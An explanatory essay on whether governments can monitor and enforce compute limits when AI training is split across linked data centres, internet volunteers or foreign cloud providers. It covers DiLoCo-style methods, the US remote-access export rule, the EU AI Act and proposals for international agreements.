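Accounting for every chip-hour at one data centre lets inspectors check a training run only if the whole run took place there. A company can instead split a run across its own large data centres, linked by dedicated optical fibre, or many owners of small clusters can cooperate on a run over the ordinary internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policymakers should distinguish between the two. They call only the company's version "distributed" and the internet version "decentralised", though other writers use the words interchangeably. A government that wants to stop a run across linked data centres knows which company to order, whereas a run over the internet may have nobody in charge.

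### Why ordinary training needs constant exchange

The usual way to spread training over many machines is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how that share would change the parameters. The groups then average their changes and apply the result to every copy before starting the next batch. Without the averaging, the copies would become different models.

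A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that needed about 235,000 rounds of averaging. Suppose its developers had used home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 million bits a second. Each copy has to send its changes and receive the average, so it transfers two 32-bit numbers per parameter:

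2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) = about 8 days per round

8 days × 235,000 rounds = about 5,000 years

Engineers can either build much faster connections, as companies with large data centres do, or exchange results much less often, as internet projects must.

### How sites can work alone between exchanges

The best-known low-communication method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It works in rounds:

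1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own data, for up to 500 steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these movements and apply the result to the shared copy, which they all use for the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50 and training at three sites changes it to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.50. The average change is +0.03, so plain averaging sets the shared value to 0.53. DiLoCo also carries forward some of the change from earlier rounds, which produced better models than plain averaging did.

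With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send one five-hundredth as much data. The model is usually slightly worse than one trained the ordinary way, and the gap grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to reach the same quality, though nobody has tested the method at anything like that scale.

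Later versions reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting. SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later rounds.

Reinforcement learning requires sites to exchange even less data, because most of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a problem, and a site can do this with a copy that is a few steps out of date. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The resulting model, INTELLECT-2, is weak evidence for the method because, according to Kryś and colleagues, later tests suggested that it performed worse than the model it started from, though the cause may be unrelated to the number of sites.

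### Linking large data centres

The largest developers already train across more than one site, mainly because it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts of electricity in each of several places than several gigawatts in one. A request to connect more than 200 megawatts to an American grid can take over 55 months. Kryś and colleagues say companies trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 in several data centres, without disclosing how far apart the centres were. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across separate campuses. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says that Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

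Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, estimates how large a training run a company could spread across many sites. Its hypothetical network has data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Together the sites would have 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilisation, they could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 500 times the 10^26 threshold, in about 100 days.

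The sites in this design average their results after every step, as in ordinary training, so the connections have to be extremely fast. Each step would take about five seconds. For a model with 72 trillion parameters and links that carry 6 × 10^15 bits a second, the delay at each step comes to:

72 × 10^12 parameters × 16 bits ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits per second) = 0.19 seconds to send the changes

4,800 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel

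That totals about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the step, so the distance would add at most five days to the run. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the price of the buildings.

The calculation is sound within its limits, but the design has not been built. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and the company would need permits in many states. In the longest-distance real test that Epoch AI mentions, in May 2025, Nvidia trained a model of 340 billion parameters between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can get power for, and to spread a run widely only when it needs around 10 gigawatts or more.

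Breakdowns are a further obstacle, because in ordinary training one failed machine can halt every site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's method for avoiding this. Each site trains at its own pace and sends pieces of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or broken sites. The researchers simulated breakdowns in a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With the work divided among eight groups of chips, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can also drop broken machines. A model trained under these conditions scored about as well as one trained without failures.

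Google simulated failures on that scale, but it trained on only about a thousand real chips, and its largest model had nine billion parameters. The run that used the most computing power trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The method also let two generations of Google chips work on the same model, even though the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest. Owners may therefore keep old chips in use for longer, and a count of the world's chips that excludes those more than a few years old would miss some of the computing power available for training.

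### Runs over the internet

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from 2024, was an early demonstration that machines with different owners on different continents could train a model of useful size. At its peak, the training run used 112 H100 chips in 14 places. The chips computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then took about eight minutes to exchange results. The model performed poorly, scoring 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%.

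*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from what was then the largest training run over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, and at least 70 participants did, with no more than 20 contributing to any one round. A scoring program tested whether each contribution improved the model and penalised those that looked copied. Participants spent 70 seconds exchanging results after every 20 minutes of computing, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1. Each participant was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so this was not a network of home computers.

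Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in an ordinary cluster with nearly twice as much computation. It scored below Llama 2 on several other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the results suggest that an internet project can now match what a leading company did about three years earlier with a model of the same size.

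| Run | Setting | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, most demanding test (2026) | Google's own chips | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | Ordinary cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Company data centre | Undisclosed | About 5 × 10^26 |

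xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in October 2025. It took about a thousand times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and newer models have probably widened the gap. Covenant-72B is already large enough to matter to a regulator under some rules but not others. Its training computation was about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and half of the 10^24 limit that MIRI's governance team proposes, but 48 times the 10^22 above which MIRI's draft would require official approval.

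### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used by the largest projects training models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading models. If both trends held, internet training would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at that scale but doubts the projects can gather enough chips this decade.

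Epoch AI concludes from two comparisons that today's networks for training models over the internet might grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. The first is with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. It reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak, and 100 days of training at that speed would come to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second is with the equipment behind Bitcoin, which is worth about $30 billion. That is roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI site that could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

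Someone would have to pay for the upper end of that range, as Bitcoin pays its miners. The best-known start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues, or about 2% of what the hardware for Colossus cost. Prime Intellect itself trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. Folding@home may also be a generous comparison, because training AI is very different from simulating proteins.

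Recent growth looks slower than 20-fold, too. Covenant-72B took eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report appeared about 15 months earlier, and that works out at roughly fivefold a year. Two runs don't make a trend, but the difference is large enough to change the forecast:

| Yearly growth after Covenant-72B | Internet run reaches 10^25 FLOP | Internet run reaches 10^26 FLOP |
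|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | Spring 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 5-fold | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

Under either assumption, internet training would pass today's legal thresholds well before it could catch up with the leading companies, and under the fivefold one it would never catch up. Internet projects are unlikely to produce the most capable models soon, but they could reach a fixed level of ability that a rule is meant to prevent. Epoch AI concludes that governments cannot rely on watching large data centres to regulate models that internet projects can train.

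### What governments could still see

Linked data centres are almost as visible as single ones. Every site in Epoch AI's 23-site design would have at least as much power as the original Colossus, and the fibre would need permits and construction crews along thousands of kilometres. But officials could not tell from outside whether two sites had worked on the same model in a given month. The company could give them this information, and a reporting threshold based on total operations covers a training run regardless of how many sites it uses, unlike the American cluster threshold of 2023.

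Training spread across small sites connected over the internet is harder to monitor. Satellite detection becomes unreliable for sites below about 10 megawatts. Location verification can confirm that a chip is at its registered address, but not which other chips it is working with. Workload classification also becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training over several providers, as Ansari notes. Chips within each site still exchange results at every training step, so methods that look for the resulting pattern in a building's power use should keep working at large sites, although nobody has tested them on a distributed run.

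Accounting for chips is the form of oversight least weakened by spreading training across many sites. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change where the chips can be but don't reduce how many a run needs. A run spread across many sites needs somewhat more chips to make up for the loss of quality. They therefore expect export controls to stay relevant and the companies with the most chips to stay ahead. They suggest that the controls also consider memory speed and the equipment that connects chips within a machine.

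Inspectors who wanted to check a declared run by repeating parts of it would need to collect more information, because the result depends on when each site's contribution arrived. In Google's system, Douillard and colleagues log the order of events so that engineers can replay a run exactly. A cooperative developer could give inspectors the same log.

Governments may come to find it harder to stop a training run than to detect it. A system that keeps training when a site breaks down will also keep training when the police close one. If the run uses linked data centres, a government can still order the company running them to stop. Kryś and colleagues worry more about networks in which the participants coordinate among themselves, because no single person or machine could switch the run off. They found in mid-2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised, though some developers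 were aiming for it. Covenant-72B still had central points. A scoring program chose which contributions to use, and the participants exchanged them through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare.

### Dividing a run among providers

The same methods make compute structuring more practical. Splitting a run among several providers at once used to be impractical for most customers because the parts had to exchange results constantly over slow connections. Kryś and colleagues judge that such splitting is now significantly more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

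Existing safeguards were not designed for training runs split across providers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme, described by Ansari, in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the legal threshold. A provider that supplies 30% of a run may have nothing to report. Combining providers' records would help only if their know-your-customer checks identified customers in a comparable form, so that accounts held by the same person or company could be matched. Even then, the combined record would leave out chips that a developer owns and runs on its own premises.

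### Comparing the countermeasures

No single proposal deals with both kinds of distributed training:

| Measure | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Works however the chips are connected | Chips sold before it began |
| Speed and memory limits for unregistered clusters | Brings smaller sites into the register | Burden on small owners |
| Information-sharing between providers | Lets one body add up a customer's use | Privately owned chips; providers abroad |
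| Inspections | Can confirm what a site is connected to | Too many small sites to visit them all |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | More sites usually involve more people | Depends on someone knowing and talking |
| Watching internet traffic | Might reveal regular exchanges between sites | Intrusive, and skilled opponents could defeat it |

The limits on unregistered clusters are the measure designed most directly for internet training. Under MIRI's draft agreement, as described in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a cluster could stay unregistered only if it had less than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed and less than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit matters because in DiLoCo and Covenant-72B every site holds a complete copy of the model, so a site with little memory can help train only a small one. A limit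 on speed alone would not cover slower chips with plenty of memory. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled the memory limit and found that it would make evasion more expensive and easier to detect, though not impossible.

The draft would also treat chips as one cluster if their owner has networked them to run work together. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* says this part cannot be enforced at the time of sale, because a seller cannot know what the buyer will connect later. Inspectors could still check how the chips are networked when they visit, and a violation would be clear even if they could not prove what the chips had computed.

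People may be a better source of evidence about a run with many sites than about one with few. If each site independently had a 2% chance of coming to the authorities' attention, the chance that at least one did would be:

1 − 0.98^10 = 18% for 10 sites

1 − 0.98^100 = 87% for 100 sites

The 2% figure is invented, and real sites are not independent, since one careful operator might run all of them. Staff who maintain the machines may also not know what the machines are used to train. Still, spreading training across more sites makes detection more likely, so whistleblower programmes and random inspections are more valuable here than their chance of success at any single site would suggest.

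Barnett suggests trying the memory limit first. If that wasn't enough, governments could lower the size at which clusters must register, or turn to internet providers or intelligence agencies. This order is sensible, because each later step intrudes on more people. Restricting research on distributed training, which Barnett also proposes, is harder to defend as a narrow measure. Google's work on it is meant to keep training going when machines fail, which any company with a very large cluster needs.

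Even the first step would require universities and medium-sized firms to register, because 16 H100s cost less than half a million dollars at $30,000 a chip. The rules could also discourage uses that governments might want. For example, Kryś and colleagues point out that several owners could train a model together on private data that none of them is willing to hand over, without the data having to leave the country it came from.

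## Where one country's enforcement stops

International law allows a state to make rules about what its companies do abroad, but not to send officials there to enforce them unless the other state agrees. The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in 1927 in the *Lotus* case. When the sites of a training run lie in different countries, one government's safety law can therefore cover the run, but its inspectors can visit the foreign sites only if the host states agree.

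Governments try to enforce safety rules beyond their borders by acting on something within their reach: the developer's head office, the building where the chips are, the market where the developer wants to sell, or the supply of chips.

### Four training runs

Suppose that several countries, including the United States, forbid training runs above 10^25 FLOP without official approval, and that someone starts each of these runs anyway:

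| Run | Who could detect it | Who could compel evidence | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American developer rents chips in Malaysia | Malaysia, through the provider; the United States, through the developer's staff and records | The United States from the developer, Malaysia from the provider | Either government |
| A Chinese developer rents chips in Texas | The provider; American officials if they ask it | The United States from the provider, China from the developer | Either government |
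| An American developer uses sites in Texas, Norway and Malaysia | Each host, but only its own part | Each host at its own site; the United States from the developer | The United States; the other hosts could only slow it down |
| A state trains a model in its own data centre and refuses to cooperate | Other states, by satellite, intelligence and chip accounts | Nobody | Nobody by legal order |

The American developer gains little protection from going abroad. California's SB 53, for example, counts the operations that went into a model wherever the chips were. American courts can order a company to hand over records it controls in other countries, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 a warrant to an American cloud company covers data it stores overseas. The host country's law can limit this access, as China's Data Security Law of 2021 does by forbidding companies from giving data stored in China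 to foreign courts or police without official permission. Even so, the US government could order the developer's managers to stop the run and prosecute them if they refused, unless they had moved abroad too.

American officials could get a warrant, seize the provider's records and cut off the Chinese developer in Texas, but they would first have to notice it. The United States never adopted the know-your-customer checks it proposed in 2024 for foreign cloud customers, so the provider may be the only one who knows there is anything to investigate.

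One host country can do little alone to stop the run in three countries. If the run required 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, divided equally among the sites, and Malaysia closed its site halfway through, the remaining half would take about 22 days instead of 14. The run would finish about a week late, provided that the software could carry on without the lost site. Formal requests for evidence between governments often take months, longer than the run itself.

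If a state refuses to cooperate, other governments could withhold chips, impose sanctions or threaten force. Withholding chips and imposing sanctions make the next training run harder, but only force could interrupt one already under way.

### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has gone furthest in using the supply of chips to control computing in other countries. Its rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

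American export law had long treated the renting of computing power as outside its scope. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the new rule narrows that position without fully reversing it. The rule does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Instead it requires a licence to supply the chip if the buyer will rent it to certain customers:

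1. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country has to consider which data centre will use it.
2. The supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for a company from a listed country. BIS decides each application case by case.
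3. If a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving its chips, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence at that point.
4. A data centre that already had such customers when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The listed countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore also counts.

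The rule would not restrict the Chinese developer in Texas, because its licence requirement applies to chips that go to a foreign country or move within one. It would not restrict the American developer in Malaysia either. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by the danger that models trained on rented chips will help foreign armed forces and intelligence services. That justification does not concern how carefully a developer tests its models, so this is not a safety rule. But a government that wanted to enforce safety rules abroad could use the same licensing system, for example by making testing a condition of a licence.

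### How much computing the limit allows

The limit is in units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-law measure of chip speed. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s

758 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.03 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (3.03 × 10^17) = 33 million seconds, or about 382 days

At 40% utilisation, a Chinese developer renting the most the rule allows without a licence would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve these times, because a chip's TPP is the same in either number format. The limit is strict enough to keep leading training runs off chips rented at one site, but it does not prevent smaller runs. The same chips would need 18 days to repeat the Covenant-72B run, the largest internet project described earlier, and 38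 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit that MIRI's governance team proposes.

Such a low limit is hard to check from outside. At Colossus's ratio of power to chips, 758 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts, and satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts. The customer might also be renting those chips at a site with 10,000, where neither photographs nor electricity bills would reveal its share. The provider's billing records would, so the rule depends on providers checking their customers and reporting what they find.

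### Adding up linked data centres

If the limit applied to each building separately, companies could avoid it by splitting compute across sites, known as compute structuring, so the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked so they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A provider with five linked sites in Johor can't rent 700 H100s at each to the same Chinese developer and count each site separately.

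This is an advance on the American cluster reports of 2023, which covered only machines in a single data centre. It works best where one operator runs all the sites and knows how they are connected. If a developer instead rented just under the limit from each of twenty unrelated providers, it would have about 15,000 H100s. Training one model across all of them with a low-communication method such as DiLoCo would reach 10^25 FLOP in 19 days, assuming the method lost no efficiency.

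Whether those twenty sites are "linked" is debatable. They would exchange results through the customer's own software, but their operators would not balance workloads among themselves. Each operator would see a small customer and have no reason to know about the other nineteen sites. BIS could discover the arrangement only by comparing the operators' customer lists, which the operators need not hand over for customers below the limit.

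Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold, and on how computing is counted toward it, before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they sell to customers from listed countries separate from the rest. That would leave inspectors fewer machines to examine.

### What a supplier has to know

The licence duty begins when a supplier has "knowledge", which, as in other American export rules, includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier that avoids asking questions can therefore still be guilty, so it has to check who owns its customers.

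But some customers are good at hiding who they work for. A start-up in Singapore with local owners and real employees might train a model under contract for a company in Shanghai. The rule covers this because the computing is "for" the Chinese company, but if the start-up conceals the contract well, the exporter has broken no law and has nothing to report.

American export law normally exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster explains that under the rule, companies can't rely on this exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use. In that case, putting an Nvidia chip into a Malaysian server doesn't exempt the chip.

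The licensing rule also creates a new enforcement gap. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, need no licence, but the same GPUs can train a language model. A company that rented 5,000 GPUs for recommendations and used them to train a language model at night would be breaking the rule, and someone would have to examine its workloads to find out. Methods for doing so have been tested only in small experiments and simulations.

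### How the rule could stop a run in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer without a licence. American officials can't seize the chips or switch them off. They can ask Malaysia to act, or add the company to the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign firms, to stop it from buying American technology. That is a serious threat to a provider that hopes to grow, but a weaker one if the provider already has all the chips it wants, because those chips may keep working for three to six years.

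BIS also puts pressure on governments. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil already need a licence whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement if exporters file reports.

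These shipments give the United States its best chance to learn where chips are going, because officials can ask before the chips leave. If a licence application is honest, BIS will know the buyer and destination of each batch. For chips already in the five countries, it relies on local authorities.

### How Asian governments and industry responded

Most of the Southeast Asian governments chose to cooperate. Singapore told the press that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore "to circumvent or violate the laws of other countries" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It was discussing the details with the United States and asking affected companies about the likely effects. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres, because Thailand does not want to be a stop on the way to China. Indonesia said it was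 reviewing the rule and consulting industry.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment as a data-centre hub since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow that growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government still told data centres to comply with the US rule on AI chips. Three days before the United States released it, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs officers to find out whether any imported chips had left the country again and, if so, whether that was legal.

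This sort of help can produce evidence that the United States could not get alone. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there after a request from the FBI. Ang reports that they found unused server racks with no GPUs, which a satellite would not have shown. The empty racks suggest that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

Singapore and Malaysia want to keep buying American chips, and under the rule they are asked to act against smugglers and foreign customers, whom they have little reason to protect. They might be less willing to help if the United States asked them to shut down a national champion for skipping a safety test.

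Industry's first reaction was cautious. The day after the announcement, Serene Nah, who runs Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific data-centre business, pointed out that the rule was still interim. The law firm Morrison Foerster, whose clients include the companies affected, calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre projects "significant but contestable". The firm encourages companies to consider raising concerns with the government, alone or through trade associations.

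China rejected the rule outright. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted and complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

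Chinese scholars had set out the objection about jurisdiction more fully in March, shortly after the United States withdrew a different licensing plan. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that American officials challenge a host country's judicial sovereignty when they inspect servers and read operating logs there. It says data centres on European or Asian soil would become something like American "enclaves", and providers would have to choose between giving Washington their customers' secrets and going without chips.

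The withdrawn plan would have applied lighter rules to purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. For purchases of more than 200,000, it would have required security assurances from the buyer's government and investment in American AI from the buyer. The investment condition supports Fudan's suspicion that such rules serve American commerce as well as security. The complaint about sovereignty is strongest where a country has no other supplier and so cannot realistically refuse. It is weaker where the host government has agreed to the terms, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted American security conditions and removed Huawei equipment in return for chips.

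### Chips from outside the American supply chain

American export law covers chips made in the United States and, under the foreign direct product rule, many chips made elsewhere with American designs, software or machines. It can therefore govern a sale of Nvidia chips from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre. Other countries can do the same only if they supply something equally hard to replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines.

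On paper, American export controls also cover Huawei's chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. Under a provision called General Prohibition 10, anyone who knows that a chip was made in violation of the rules may not take part in any transaction involving it. The warning may deter a bank or data centre that does business with the United States. It has little force inside China, where exporters don't file reports on Ascend chips, American customs officers don't see them, and owners don't need an American licence to get more.

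Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, these chips equal about 690,000 H100s. That is only 3% to 4% of a world stock of 20 million, but if they all worked together at 40% utilisation, they would reach a training limit of 10^26 FLOP in just over four days.

The November rule is meant to slow this by requiring chip factories and packaging firms outside China to make stricter checks before they handle advanced chips for certain designers. It can do little about a Chinese factory that already has the machines it needs. If Huawei began exporting large numbers of chips, a data centre in Malaysia could also offer computing power without American hardware, and the threat to cut off supplies would be much weaker there.

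Every restriction gives Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei. Fudan University suggests that the United States has noticed that a complete cutoff could speed up China's own chip production, while limited sales of weaker chips could keep China behind. The trade-off is slightly different for safety rules. An Nvidia chip sold to China under licence appears in American sales records and might in future support location tests, while a Huawei chip bought in its place does neither. But each licensed chip also adds to the computing power of a state that does not have to let anyone check how it uses the chip.

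### The European approach

The EU enforces its rules through access to its market. The AI Act's duties apply to a developer that offers a model in the EU, regardless of where the training chips were located or who made them. A large foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU to keep its documents and answer the Commission. The Commission can demand information, test the model, restrict its sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

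The American rule and the AI Act overlap less than one might expect. Take a Chinese developer whose run is above both thresholds and who needs a licence under the American rule:

| Chips | Model sold in the EU | Model kept for the developer's own use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips rented in Malaysia | Both apply | Only the American rule applies |
| Huawei chips in China | Only the AI Act applies | Neither applies |

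The Commission has no chips to withhold and no inspectors at foreign data centres. It can learn about a training run on Huawei chips because the developer wants European customers, but it has to rely on the developer's account. By the time it orders a model off the market, the training is over. Withdrawing the model also does little once people have downloaded the weights.

The Commission can examine a model and require the developer to reduce the risks it finds, whereas a BIS licence determines only who may use the hardware. The two approaches would work better together if BIS told the Commission about large training runs on rented chips, so that the Commission could ask for the test results. Neither body is legally required to do this. A state that trains a dangerous model on its own chips for its own use is not covered by either approach.

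### An international agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes making a country's supply of advanced chips depend on its safety regulation. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor whether each country's regulation of leading AI developers met a common standard. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would allow advanced chips to go only to countries the agency had certified. National regulators could require data centres to report how customers use them.

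The agency would get most of its information through these regulators, so it would not need an inspector in every building. This would be a real improvement for the run in three countries, because all three hosts would collect similar records and one body could see that the parts belonged together. The host of a rented cluster would also have a reason to act against a foreign developer, because otherwise it could lose its own supply of chips.

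The plan has the same weak point as the American rule, since certification is worth less to a country that makes its own chips. China could stay outside and use Huawei's chips, or join and refuse a difficult inspection. Even the nuclear agency cannot force a state to comply. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other countries have a veto. But Belfield's agency would not need China to begin, and a system covering only buyers of American chips would still include most of the world's computing power.

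### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI's governance team, proposes a coalition led by the two countries that would be hardest to bind under Belfield's plan. The coalition would enforce the kind of regime Barnett assumes, with a training limit, chip tracking and restrictions on research.

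This proposal would reveal more than any other. Its registration limit is 16 H100s, compared with the 758 that the American rule allows a Chinese customer. Each leading power would know where the other's clusters were, and the two would have agreed on ways to check how those clusters were used. If a training run crossed borders, each host country would already have a duty to act on the part it hosted.

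The treaty would also require the most of governments. Each would have to give up training runs that it might consider essential to its security and accept checks that mostly do not exist yet at full scale. The treaty proposal acknowledges that the political will is missing. If a state joined and then expelled the inspectors, the fourth problem in the table would return, though the other members would at least know how many registered chips that state had when the inspectors left.

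### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a much lighter arrangement, a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the compact. The G20 includes the United States and China, along with Indonesia and Brazil, two of the countries newly subject to American licensing.

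Governments would learn from disclosure about dangers that developers had noticed, possibly including incidents during training runs, but not where the chips were. The independent checks could reveal more if they covered computing records. An auditor could then, for example, compare a developer's declared runs with its bills from foreign providers. Negotiators have not settled what the checks would include, and a principle that every member can accept may leave each free to choose its own auditors.

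The compact also faces American opposition to global AI regulation, which Euronews reported eleven days before the British announcement (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi have made more progress bilaterally. In September 2026 their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule took effect.

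Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported that they had also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Export controls and AI chips remained in dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

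None of these commitments depends on counting hardware, and hardware checks would not help verify the most definite one. An inspector who knew about every chip in a military data centre still could not tell whether an officer had made the decision to fire.

The incident channel is more useful for training runs, though each side learns only what the other decides to share. If American analysts saw cooling equipment appear at an undeclared site in Inner Mongolia, they could ask China about it through the channel, and China could do the same for a site in Texas. A refusal to answer would not prove anything, but each government could infer from a pattern of refusals how the other was likely to behave under a treaty.
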